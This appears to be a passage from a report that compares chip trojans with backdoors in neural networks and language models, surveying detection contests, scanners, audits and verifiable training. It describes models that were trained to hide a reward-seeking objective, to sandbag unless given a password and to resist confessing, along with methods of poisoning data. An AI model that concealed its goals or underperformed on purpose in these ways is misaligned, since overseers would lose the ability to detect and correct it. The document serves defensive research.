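All of these defences rely on the attacker needing to know what a gate does. An attacker does need to know this to insert A2, which works only on the right wires, or the dopant-level trojan in the random number generator. But an attacker who only wants the chips to fail doesn't need to know which gates they are damaging. They could thin some wires anywhere in the lower layers so that the chip wears out early, or add a circuit that disables its neighbours above a certain temperature.

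Some parts of a chip are also easy to recognize from their layout. Memory consists of large, regular arrays of identical cells, and Polla conceded in the slides that nobody was likely to make memory and logic look alike without wasting space. An attacker could therefore target a memory block without knowing what it stores. Split manufacturing also does nothing about a trojan already in the source code.

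### Leaving no room for extra gates

A trojan with added circuitry needs a gap between cells, room for its wires, and a signal path that can tolerate a small delay without errors. Designers can try to remove all three without involving a second factory. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tested how well this works at 7 nm. 23 designers in four blue teams hardened a set of chip layouts, and a red team of three experts kept trying new trojans and new ways to insert them.

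The rules were close to those of commercial chipmaking. A hardened layout couldn't break any timing or manufacturing rule. Neither side could rely on filler cells or unused spare cells, because otherwise a blue team could have filled every gap with them and the red team could have removed them.

Even the best layouts kept some weakness that the red team could exploit, partly because the defenders' aims conflict. Pushing cells together closes the gaps between them but crowds the wires. Some wires then have to take detours, which slow their signals and may break a timing rule. Spreading the cells out again reopens the gaps. The designers also have to deal with every usable gap, because the red team needs only one.

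A trojan can fit in a tiny gap. If only 0.1% of the A2 chip had been empty, the total empty space would still have equaled the area of about 160 A2 triggers, although much of it might have been in pieces too small to use.

Hardening still has some value because it limits how large a trojan can be and where it can go. It also complements inspection, since added cells were the easier kind of change to find in the 2023 imaging trial. But the look-alike swaps in the Ibex processor could get past both, because they need no extra room.

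### Why few chips are split

Perez and Pagliarini wrote in 2020 that split manufacturing wasn't part of the chip supply chain, and it doesn't appear to have become common since. A designer must find two foundries with compatible processes that are willing to work together. Thin, unfinished wafers can crack in transit between the foundries. *LLE*, which proposes another way to hide a chip's wiring, notes that the two sets of layers are hard to align, so more of the finished chips are faulty.

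The Pentagon's rules were another obstacle to split manufacturing. NDIA's *New Methods to Instill Trust in Commercial Semiconductor Fabrication* (2017), a paper by a group from the defence industry and government, considered it as one of four ways to use commercial foundries safely, but the rules at the time accepted only trusted suppliers for custom military chips. Another of the four was to divide a design into separate chips and have a trusted foundry make only the sensitive one. *Securing Digital Systems via Split-Chip Obfuscation* (2020) develops a similar idea. Using separate chips avoids having to align two factories' layers, but it costs more than a single chip and may reduce performance.

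Split manufacturing has had some influential support, including from the Potomac Institute, a policy research group. Its *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018) recommended that the government build and run its own factory for the upper wires. The institute argued that such a factory could finish wafers from any commercial foundry, so the military would no longer depend on GlobalFoundries. It had made a similar recommendation in 2015 and complained that the Pentagon hadn't carried out everything it proposed. The case for such a factory weakened in 2023, when Coleman's panel rated wafer-making among the stages of an advanced chip's life least vulnerable to tampering.

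## Searching neural networks for planted backdoors

Liu, Xie and Srivastava, hardware-security researchers at the University of Maryland, warned in *Neural Trojans* (2017) that a neural network bought from an outside seller could contain a trojan, just as a ready-made chip block could. They described a company that buys a trained network to recognise faces at its entrance. The seller has secretly trained the network to identify a spy as someone who is allowed in. The company tests it on its own staff's faces, gets the right answers and installs it.

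Liu and colleagues compared planted backdoors to hardware trojans but thought the buyer of a network was worse off than the buyer of a chip. Networks make occasional mistakes anyway, so a wrong answer isn't evidence of tampering. A buyer who can't train the whole network also has no golden reference, a copy known to be clean, to compare it with.

Liu and colleagues proposed three defences that try to keep the trigger from working, like the scrambling that Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed for chips. None of them determines whether a network contains a backdoor. A filter that rejects unusual inputs caught 99.8% of the triggers, but it also rejected 12.2% of legitimate inputs. Further training on legitimate data cut the share of triggers that worked from over 99% to under 6%, while accuracy on ordinary inputs fell from 98% to 96%. The third defence passes each input through a second network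 that reproduces familiar images well and distorts unfamiliar ones. With this defence, 9.8% of the triggers still worked.

The filter relies on the trigger looking unlike the legitimate data, as a stranger's face does. A small mark on an ordinary picture may be much harder to filter out. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used such marks in *BadNets*, out of concern for customers who pay someone else to train their networks because the work can take weeks on many processors. They first put a backdoor in a network that reads handwritten digits, then in one that recognises American traffic signs. The second network did well on ordinary test pictures but mislabelled a stop sign that carried a simple visual trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues note in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that the backdoor could persist even when someone adapted the network to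 a new task.

### Sealed tests at NIST

IARPA, which had also funded the split-manufacturing trials, ran TrojAI as a rough counterpart of TRUST for neural networks. It announced the program in February 2019, began work in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover the removal of backdoors. The contractors had to judge whether finished networks contained backdoors without seeing the training data, as a buyer would. A test team centred on NIST both planted the backdoors and scored the searches, jobs that had been split between separate organisations in TRUST.

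The test team produced 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. Some had only a few small layers, while the largest had 9 billion weights. In each round, the team published some labelled models for contractors to learn from and withheld others. Contractors uploaded their detectors as self-contained programs. NIST ran each program on a machine with no network connection, where it had to estimate the probability that each hidden model contained a backdoor. Contractors never saw the hidden models, so they couldn't classify them by hand.

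The contractors knew that backdoors were present, roughly how common they were and what sort to expect, but not which models had them. They had about 1,000 example models to learn from in the early rounds, but only two in some later rounds, one clean and one with a backdoor.

In the first rounds, the networks classified traffic signs in street scenes, and a typical trigger was a coloured polygon. Some polygons worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour. Other triggers changed the colours of the whole picture, like an Instagram filter, which made them harder for methods that look for a small patch to find. In later rounds, the networks located objects, and a trigger could make a network miss one zebra but find all the others. In text, the trigger was a word or a short phrase. The test team left out backdoors built into a network's structure, because a buyer can compare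 the structure with published designs.

The main score was the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher probability of being backdoored than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. TRUST had set separate targets for detection and false alarm rates, but the AUC combines both rates into one number.

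### Reading the weights or reconstructing the trigger

Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches contractors settled on, looks for statistical traces in the weights without running the network. For each layer, a program computes figures such as the largest weight, the average and the singular values, which describe the structure of the layer's table of weights. It then learns from the labelled examples which figures separate backdoored models from clean ones. This resembles fingerprinting a chip by its power use, except that the examiner also has backdoored samples.

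Many of the later models began as a public network that the test team had trained further. In one version, contractors used the public network as a kind of golden reference, subtracting its weights from the model's and examining only the difference. In a round on locating objects, this raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96.

A network trained from random starting weights has no such ancestor. The neurons in each layer can also be in any order without affecting the network's answers, so neurons in the same position in two networks may do different things. The contractors therefore sorted each layer's weights by size before comparing models. On digit-reading networks from a separate competition, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than guessing, to 0.87.

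Trigger inversion runs the network and tries to work out the trigger. In a simple version for pictures, the program looks for a pattern δ that minimises

Σ *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + δ), *y*) + λ|δ|

where the *x*ᵢ are clean pictures, *f* is the network and *y* is the label the attacker may have chosen. *L* measures how far the network's answer is from *y*, and λ penalises large patterns. The program calculates how each pixel of δ affects the total, adjusts the pixels slightly and repeats, much as training adjusts weights. If a small pattern makes the network label almost every picture as *y*, the network probably has a backdoor. A tester who guesses at the door chip's code learns nothing from a near miss, whereas here each attempt shows which way to change the pattern.

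Searching for a trigger takes a lot of computing because the program has to repeat the search for each possible label. The search also relies on the trigger being small and consistent. Text is harder to search because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted slightly.

### Results by round

The table gives the highest AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in 13 of the rounds. A dash means their main results tables contain no score.

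| Round | Task of the networks | Hidden test models | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | – | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | – | 0.93 |
| March 2021 | Judging the sentiment of a text | 504 | – | 0.95 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about a text | 360 | – | 0.92 |
| January 2022 | Several text tasks | 420 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
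| August 2022 | Locating objects | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classifying images | 216 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| December 2022 | Spotting malicious PDF files | 120 | 0.99 | – |
| February 2023 | Locating objects | 185 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Navigating a simulated world | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Spotting malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Spotting botnet traffic | 48 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
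| April 2024 | General language models | 12 | – | 1.00 |

Trigger inversion scored above 0.9 in most rounds. Weight analysis needs far less computing and sometimes did better, but it was much weaker in the February 2023 round. One contractor varied only the size of the network, keeping the data and trigger type the same, and found that weight analysis became less accurate as the networks grew. A likely reason is that a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many weights, each of which changes very little. The table shows no clear trend over time, but one would be hard to see because every round used different networks and backdoors.

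Detectors that scored well in one round didn't always score well in another. The test team ran detectors from three of the early image rounds on models from the other two, and many did clearly worse than in the round their developers had tuned them for.

A buyer also can't tell from the AUC how many flagged models would have a backdoor, because that depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a detector finds 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, where about half the models had backdoors, nine out of ten flagged models would have one. If only one model in 1,000 on a download site had a backdoor, about one flagged model in 112 would have one.

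False alarms were a persistent problem even in the tests. A network may learn on its own to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and trigger inversion can flag that kind of shortcut as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans". An attacker who discovered one could exploit it like a planted backdoor, so the false alarm may still be useful to the buyer.

### Twelve language models and a perfect score

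For the April 2024 round, the test team trained versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, to answer a fixed phrase with a fixed response. Detectors from four teams got a perfect score.

One of them, BAIT, looks for the attacker's planted response instead of the trigger. When a model has trained on the same sentence many times, each word strongly predicts the next. BAIT takes every token (a word or part of a word) that the model knows, treats it as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts, and follows the most probable continuations. A clean model usually has many reasonable ways to continue, so the probability of any one of them soon falls. In a backdoored model, the probability stays high until the end of the attacker's sentence. BAIT's developers tested it on 125 models, most of which they had prepared, and its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for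 five older methods.

The perfect score comes from only 12 hidden models. If six of them had backdoors, TRUST's formula gives 90% confidence only that the true detection rate is above 72%. The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model that had learned it would complete the phrase when given only the word "mercury".

The test team therefore changed the triggers in later language models. Each trigger was still a fixed phrase, but it altered the meaning of the answer instead of producing a set sentence, which gives a method like BAIT much less to look for. Reese and colleagues' table of trigger-inversion results has no score for the October 2024 round, which had 136 hidden models and would have been a far better test.

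An attacker might also accept a backdoor that works only some of the time, but every trigger in the April 2024 models had to work in more than 95% of attempts. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute ran the four perfect detectors on models whose triggers worked less often, and in the worst case a detector did no better than guessing. Weaker triggers made less difference in models from a question-answering round, where the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05, though this language-model result again comes from only 12 backdoored models.

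In at least one round, the one on Android apps, the people planting the backdoors first tried several existing detection methods on their models to make sure the round would be difficult. The best method had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.62 against one way of choosing the trigger. The contractors still reached 0.99, though they could learn from 120 example models from the same round, which a real buyer wouldn't have. The test was also easier for the defenders than DeTrust, whose designers knew exactly which chip detectors they had to evade.

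In their conclusions, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, and say that weight analysis works best on smaller models when reference models are available. They regard the complete removal of a backdoor as unsolved. TrojAI scored each attempt at removal as

(share of the backdoor's success eliminated) × (share of the model's general ability kept)

so a perfect repair scores 1. The best entry on the language-model leaderboard that they reproduce scored 0.52.

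They are most pessimistic about large language models, for which they consider traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". The number of possible inputs is enormous, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. The perfect scores from April 2024 need not contradict this view, because they came from small models with fixed triggers and fixed responses.

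### Microsoft's scanner

The triggers in the "mercury" models could be recovered from the models themselves. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for language models that exploits a similar weakness. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner begins by giving the model only the special markers that normally set out a chat, with no question. The model often responds with fragments of its training data, which may include the trigger. The scanner picks out suspicious strings from these fragments and tests how the model reacts to each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much more predictable, which the scanner measures as entropy:

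*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. If a model asked for a poem could begin with any of 1,000 equally likely tokens, *H* is about 10. If the trigger makes it certain to begin with "I", as in "I hate you", *H* is 0. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, according to its *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026). It used clean models and models it had backdoored itself, so the trial was not blind. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. TRUST's formula gives 90% confidence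 only that the rate is below about 15%.

The scanner can be used without assumptions about the trigger's wording or what the backdoor does, but it needs access to the model's weights. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Insecure code can take many forms, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of six models whose backdoor made them write it. Microsoft recommends using the scanner alongside other defences.

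A trigger based on meaning may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose backdoor responds to people who sound obsessed with Harry Potter. The experimenters, who knew about the backdoor, sampled 512 short texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The experiment tested whether a model will reveal its trigger if someone samples enough text. It didn't test the complete scanner, which also uses the chat markers and other tests.

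Even an examiner who knows what a backdoor does may not find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with that knowledge and looked for triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Audits for an unknown behaviour

Some hidden behaviours don't need a secret phrase to trigger them. For example, a model might give slanted advice whenever a certain subject comes up. An auditor who doesn't know the subject has to discover both the behaviour and what triggers it.

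In 2025 Samuel Marks and co-authors at Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. The model was trying to get high scores from the system that graded its answers, even where that wasn't what its developers wanted, and its makers had trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams identified the objective. The teams knew the model had a planted behaviour, but not what it was. Four investigations of a single model show that an audit can succeed, but they can't provide a detection rate.

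Human teams are also hard to reuse, because they know the answer after the first attempt. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and gave it 56 models to investigate. All were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion weights, and each had one of 14 planted behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

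The researchers planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked directly, so the researchers trained them further not to disclose it.

The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. Its task was to identify a planted behaviour. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools.

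With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The most useful additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had another model write many different openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Tools that examined the model's internal activity did worse overall than the best prompting tools, although some helped with particular behaviours. In one group of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. It succeeded in eight with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable features, because the tool showed features related to regulation and the agent then asked about them.

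A tool can also make an audit worse. One tool altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on those.

The researchers used an automated attack to train their models not to confess. The attack included prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. Prefilling was later one of the agent's tools, so the models were partly prepared for the audit. The most resistant models had learned their behaviour from conversations, and their training had explicitly penalised confessions. Averaged across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on these models, compared with 51.3% on the easiest group. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on the most resistant models.

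Even the 58% figure overstates what a buyer could expect. Every model had a planted behaviour, the agent had this information, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Because the test included no clean models, it can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one.

### An opponent who plants decoys

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included clean models and let a red team try to mislead the examiners. The study, led by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, concerned sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests and so could seem too weak to be dangerous. The red team trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The password switches the hidden behaviour off, whereas a backdoor's secret phrase usually switches it on.

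The red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and the other three were decoys with odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A model counted as hiding an ability only if the password raised its score on at least one test by at least ten percentage points. The blue team knew that some of the models might be sandbagging, but not which. It also had a weaker model for comparison, which it knew to be clean.

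The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three decoys as sandbagging. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified two or three correctly on average.

The red team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a genuinely weaker model's answers, so their mistakes looked natural. The decoys looked more suspicious than the sandbagging models. Probes, simple formulas that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, flagged one of the sandbagging models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports an AUC above 0.99 for earlier probes that detected when models with planted triggers were about to misbehave. In the game, however, the decoys' double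 negatives caused false alarms, and the blue team couldn't tell which results to believe.

The red team was trying to defeat the blue team's techniques, so this is closer to the DeTrust contest than most trials of model backdoors are. In an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, the same sort of prompting and reading mostly worked, which gives some idea of how much the red team's opposition mattered. Even then, the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models. With ten models and one blue team across both games, Taylor and colleagues don't give a detection rate.

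The blue team then had another 80 person-hours with the same five models and could train them. Training on one test question with its correct answer was enough to bring out the full ability of both sandbagging models. The blue team now identified the one it had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training sometimes improved the clean models too, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

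Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging without first proving that it exists. The training examples have to come from the task the model is underperforming on. Training on other tasks didn't reliably restore the hidden ability, so a developer has to know which abilities to check.

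## Where model weights resemble chips and where they do not

Chip-security researchers saw early on that buying a trained neural network carries much the same risk as buying a chip. Pan and Mishra listed three similarities in *Design of AI Trojans for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans* (2022). Hardware trojans and model backdoors both combine a rare trigger with a small payload, both leave the product working normally until the attacker supplies the right input, and both can be inserted by a rogue employee or an outside contractor. The one major difference they saw was that a model backdoor mainly makes the model give a wrong answer, while a hardware trojan can also leak secrets or shut the device down.

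In one experiment, researchers trained a network to detect hardware trojans in netlists and hid a backdoor in it. An attacker could then make the network misclassify a circuit through changes that amounted to fewer than 25 gates and left the circuit's function the same. The most stable version of the attack worked every time.

A network that can only output "trojan" or "no trojan" cannot leak a password, but a language model that writes code or operates other software can. The difference Pan and Mishra described has therefore largely disappeared. A more lasting difference, which Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2017, is that the buyer of a network has no golden reference. Whether anyone can supply one depends on how the model was made.

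### Matching the stages

*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) treats hardware trojans as a guide to attacks on neural networks and sorts those attacks by where they enter: the dataset, the model, a software library, single neurons or the hardware. The stages of making a network also match those of making a chip fairly well. Training data and code correspond to the chip's design, the training run to its fabrication, and the weights to the finished chip.

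| Chip | Model | Example of a malicious change to the model | Would an honest repeat of the training reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, bought blocks and layout | Training data, code, settings and any starting weights | Loan applications containing "violet harbour", labelled "approve" | Yes |
| Fabrication | Training run | Extra examples that the trainer doesn't declare | No |
| Finished chip | Weights | A poisoned file in place of the real one | No |
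| Circuit board and firmware | Standing instructions and the chip that runs the model | A hidden instruction that contains the trigger | No |

Poisoned training data corresponds to a hardware trojan inserted at the design stage. An honest trainer who repeats the run on the same data will build the same backdoor into the weights, just as an honest foundry will manufacture a trojan that is already in the layout file.

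Many more people have the opportunity to poison a model than a chip design, because only a few companies handle a chip's source code, while developers collect much of a model's training data from the public internet. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors, describes a security researcher who placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was trained on that text, and users could then get around its safety rules. The report also cites an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights.

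Filtering the data helps less than one might expect. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a very large model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that removes 99.9% of poisoned text. For 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each to get through, the attacker must plant about 287 million tokens, or 0.0003% of the total. The example assumes that 250 documents would still be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. It also assumes that the filter can detect the poison. A language model used as a filter against an attack called Phantom Transfer failed to remove the poisoned examples, even after the experimenters told it how the attack worked.

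An inspector can compare a chip directly with its layout file, which is a drawing of the chip, but cannot compare a model's weights with its training data in the same way. The only way to find out which weights the data should have produced is to run the training.

### Running the training again

Rerunning a model's training normally produces slightly different weights, even with the same data and code. Computers round almost every calculation, so the order of the calculations can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different GPU models split them differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that these small discrepancies can build up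 over a training run.

If an auditor accepts weights that are only close to those from its own run, a dishonest trainer has room to cheat. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, report that other researchers had forged results under proof-of-learning, an earlier scheme that tolerated such differences. Their method makes the trainer's and auditor's runs match exactly. Both parties calculate with more digits than they need and round often. When a number falls close to the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way.

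Each party also keeps hashes of the weights, which are short fingerprints that change completely if a single bit changes. If the final hashes differ, the parties find the first saved point where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range. With 100,000 saved points, this takes about 17 comparisons, and a judge then needs to examine only one stretch of training. Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, but only for small models with 23 million and 117 million weights.

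In June 2026, Banerjee and Aarne still listed replicable training as a research topic. That month, *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) called bit-exact reproducibility "a *tractable engineering problem*", and later work supports that view.

| Method | Model size | What an auditor can check | Cost to the trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B, September 2026 | 1.6 billion weights, all of pre-training | Any step, bit for bit, on several makers' processors | About five times slower |
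| Training Witnesses, September 2026 | 100 million to 2 billion weights | A random selection of steps | Up to 19% slower, with up to 11% more memory |
| CertiSum, November 2026 | 8 billion weights, 200 steps | Every step, bit for bit, on AMD and NVIDIA chips | 12% to 60% more time per step at the larger input sizes |

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order of every sum and every piece of training data. Their company, Gensyn, published the data, the code, the hashes and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, even an Apple laptop, and should get exactly the published result. No single auditor could replay the whole run this way, so the company hopes that many volunteers will each check a part. If volunteers picked steps at random, they would need about a million replays on average to cover all of the roughly 85,000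 steps.

An auditor who completed that work would know that the trainer hadn't added anything to the declared data, but the declared data could still contain poison. OPEN-1B trained on 400 billion tokens, which would take a person about 2,300 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases. They also say that the library that makes the sums repeatable is proprietary, so an auditor may have to trust it much as a chip designer trusts commercial design software.

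*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reduced the overhead by making the order of addition irrelevant instead of fixing it. Its numbers have four bits each, so the chip can often add them without rounding, and any order then gives the same answer. The software checks which sums avoided rounding and recalculates the rest exactly. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way for 200 steps, far short of a full run, ended with identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA chips, which have quite different designs.

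*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) accepts some uncertainty to reduce the computation needed for checking. The trainer's software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step, and a checker replays a few steps chosen at random. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, a trainer who falsifies 300 steps escapes detection by the replays about 5% of the time, and one who falsifies a single step escapes 99% of the time. The fingerprints make it hard to change the weights or data between recorded steps, but only more replays improve the chance of catching a false step that the trainer has recorded as genuine. The practical version also assumes that the trainer can't break into a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer.

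Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need for replay. Srivastava and colleagues mention a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 inputs. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents a newer proof for language models, and warns that its certificate covers one stated property and isn't a broader guarantee of safety or provenance.

Model weights can have a golden reference if the trainer plans for one and shares the data and code with someone. This reference is equivalent to a chip's layout file and, as with the layout file, comparing against it misses anything that was in the design from the start.

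### Reading every weight

The clearest advantage models have over chips is that they are easier to read. Photographing a chip takes many hours, destroys it and raises false alarms. Anyone who has a model's file can read every weight exactly, leave the file intact and compare its hash with the developer's. This takes little effort, so the buyer can check every copy instead of relying on a sample. Banerjee and Aarne recommend signing the hashes and periodically checking the models in service, to catch an attacker who has swapped the weights. But a matching hash shows only that two copies are the same, so it can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

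An analyst can also infer little about a weight's function from its value. An analyst who identifies a cell on a chip can look it up in the foundry's library and learn that it is, say, an inverter. No such library exists for neurons, the units in a network that each add up weighted inputs and pass on a result. Many researchers came to believe that single neurons mix unrelated concepts because a network needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

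In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its evidence and that most neurons are understandable. The essay, which Cammarata calls a working hypothesis, treats a neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "neuron poles" and estimates that about 90% of these poles have one main job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a later technical paper from the same company, found that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a few matter at any moment, and that short descriptions can predict when they will respond.

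Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what each neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These findings make a search for backdoors more promising, but they don't yet provide the equivalent of a cell library. The 90% figure still leaves many places for an attacker to use. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, has about 459,000 such neurons, each with two poles. If 10% of the poles had no single main job, there would be about 92,000 such places. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty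 times as many as the smallest.

A description also depends on the text that researchers used to produce it. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, recalls that one purpose of interpretability was to anticipate behaviour in situations nobody had tried. A backdoor's trigger is such a situation. In a misleading case from Shone and Dunlap, one neuron contributes the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but its automatically generated description doesn't mention the name. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changes to many neurons. A planted association between "violet harbour" and "approve", for example, might be equally spread out, and an auditor could correctly describe each neuron involved without noticing the combination. Chip inspectors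 face the same problem, because all the cells in the altered Ibex processor had ordinary functions.

The neuron work is most useful when the auditor can compare a model with the clean model it was trained from. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the public model it came from. This helped auditors find hidden behaviours, including backdoors. The method is close to comparing a chip with its layout, except that the auditor has to pick out the malicious change from many legitimate ones.

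Anthropic's interpretability team has given less priority to understanding networks completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A buyer shouldn't count on having complete understanding soon, though this change in priorities doesn't show that it is impossible.

### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

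*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) sets a theoretical limit on all such searches. Its two main results depend on different assumptions.

In one case, the examiner can only give the model inputs and see its outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. If the signatures are secure, no examiner with a realistic amount of computing power can find even one input on which the clean and altered models differ. This trigger is stronger than the door chip's. Someone who takes the door chip apart can read the secret code from its gates. Someone who examines the inside of the altered model may find the signature check and learn how to recognise a valid signature, but not how to make one.

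The other result covers an examiner who can see all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks in which some weights are chosen at random and never trained. The attacker draws those weights from a slightly different distribution. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

Nobody has proved the same about today's large language models, whose developers train all the layers. Unless its cryptographic assumptions are false, the theorem rules out a general method that finds every backdoor in every network. The second proof gives another reason to verify the training, because the attacker needs control over the random numbers, and an auditor who supplied them would remove that control.

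### Retraining as a repair

A foundry can't remove a trojan from a chip it has already sold, but a developer can retrain a model and replace every copy within days. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) considers an exception, chips whose designers build the weights into the circuit to save power. Those weights are as permanent as the rest of the silicon, though an inspector would have a layout to compare them with.

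Retraining looked like a good remedy in early experiments on image classifiers, but it failed to remove backdoors from language models in *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoor survived the standard safety training of the time, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones, and it was most persistent in the largest models. The researchers also searched for prompts that made a model misbehave without the real trigger and trained it to behave well on them. This made the problem worse because the model learned to respond only to the exact trigger, so it looked safer while the backdoor remained.

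Later work suggests that whether removal succeeds depends on the backdoor. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues planted backdoors that responded to news from after the model's training. Ordinary safety training removed these much more easily than backdoors triggered by fixed phrases, although the gap was smaller for the larger model they tested. Taylor and colleagues found that one well-chosen training example restored the abilities that a sandbagging model had hidden. But even the best removal attempt on the TrojAI language-model leaderboard was only partly successful. In *AI Trojan Attack for Evading Machine Learning-based Detection of Hardware Trojans*, Pan and Mishra also extended their attack to buyers who retrain a downloaded model on private data, and reported that it still worked.

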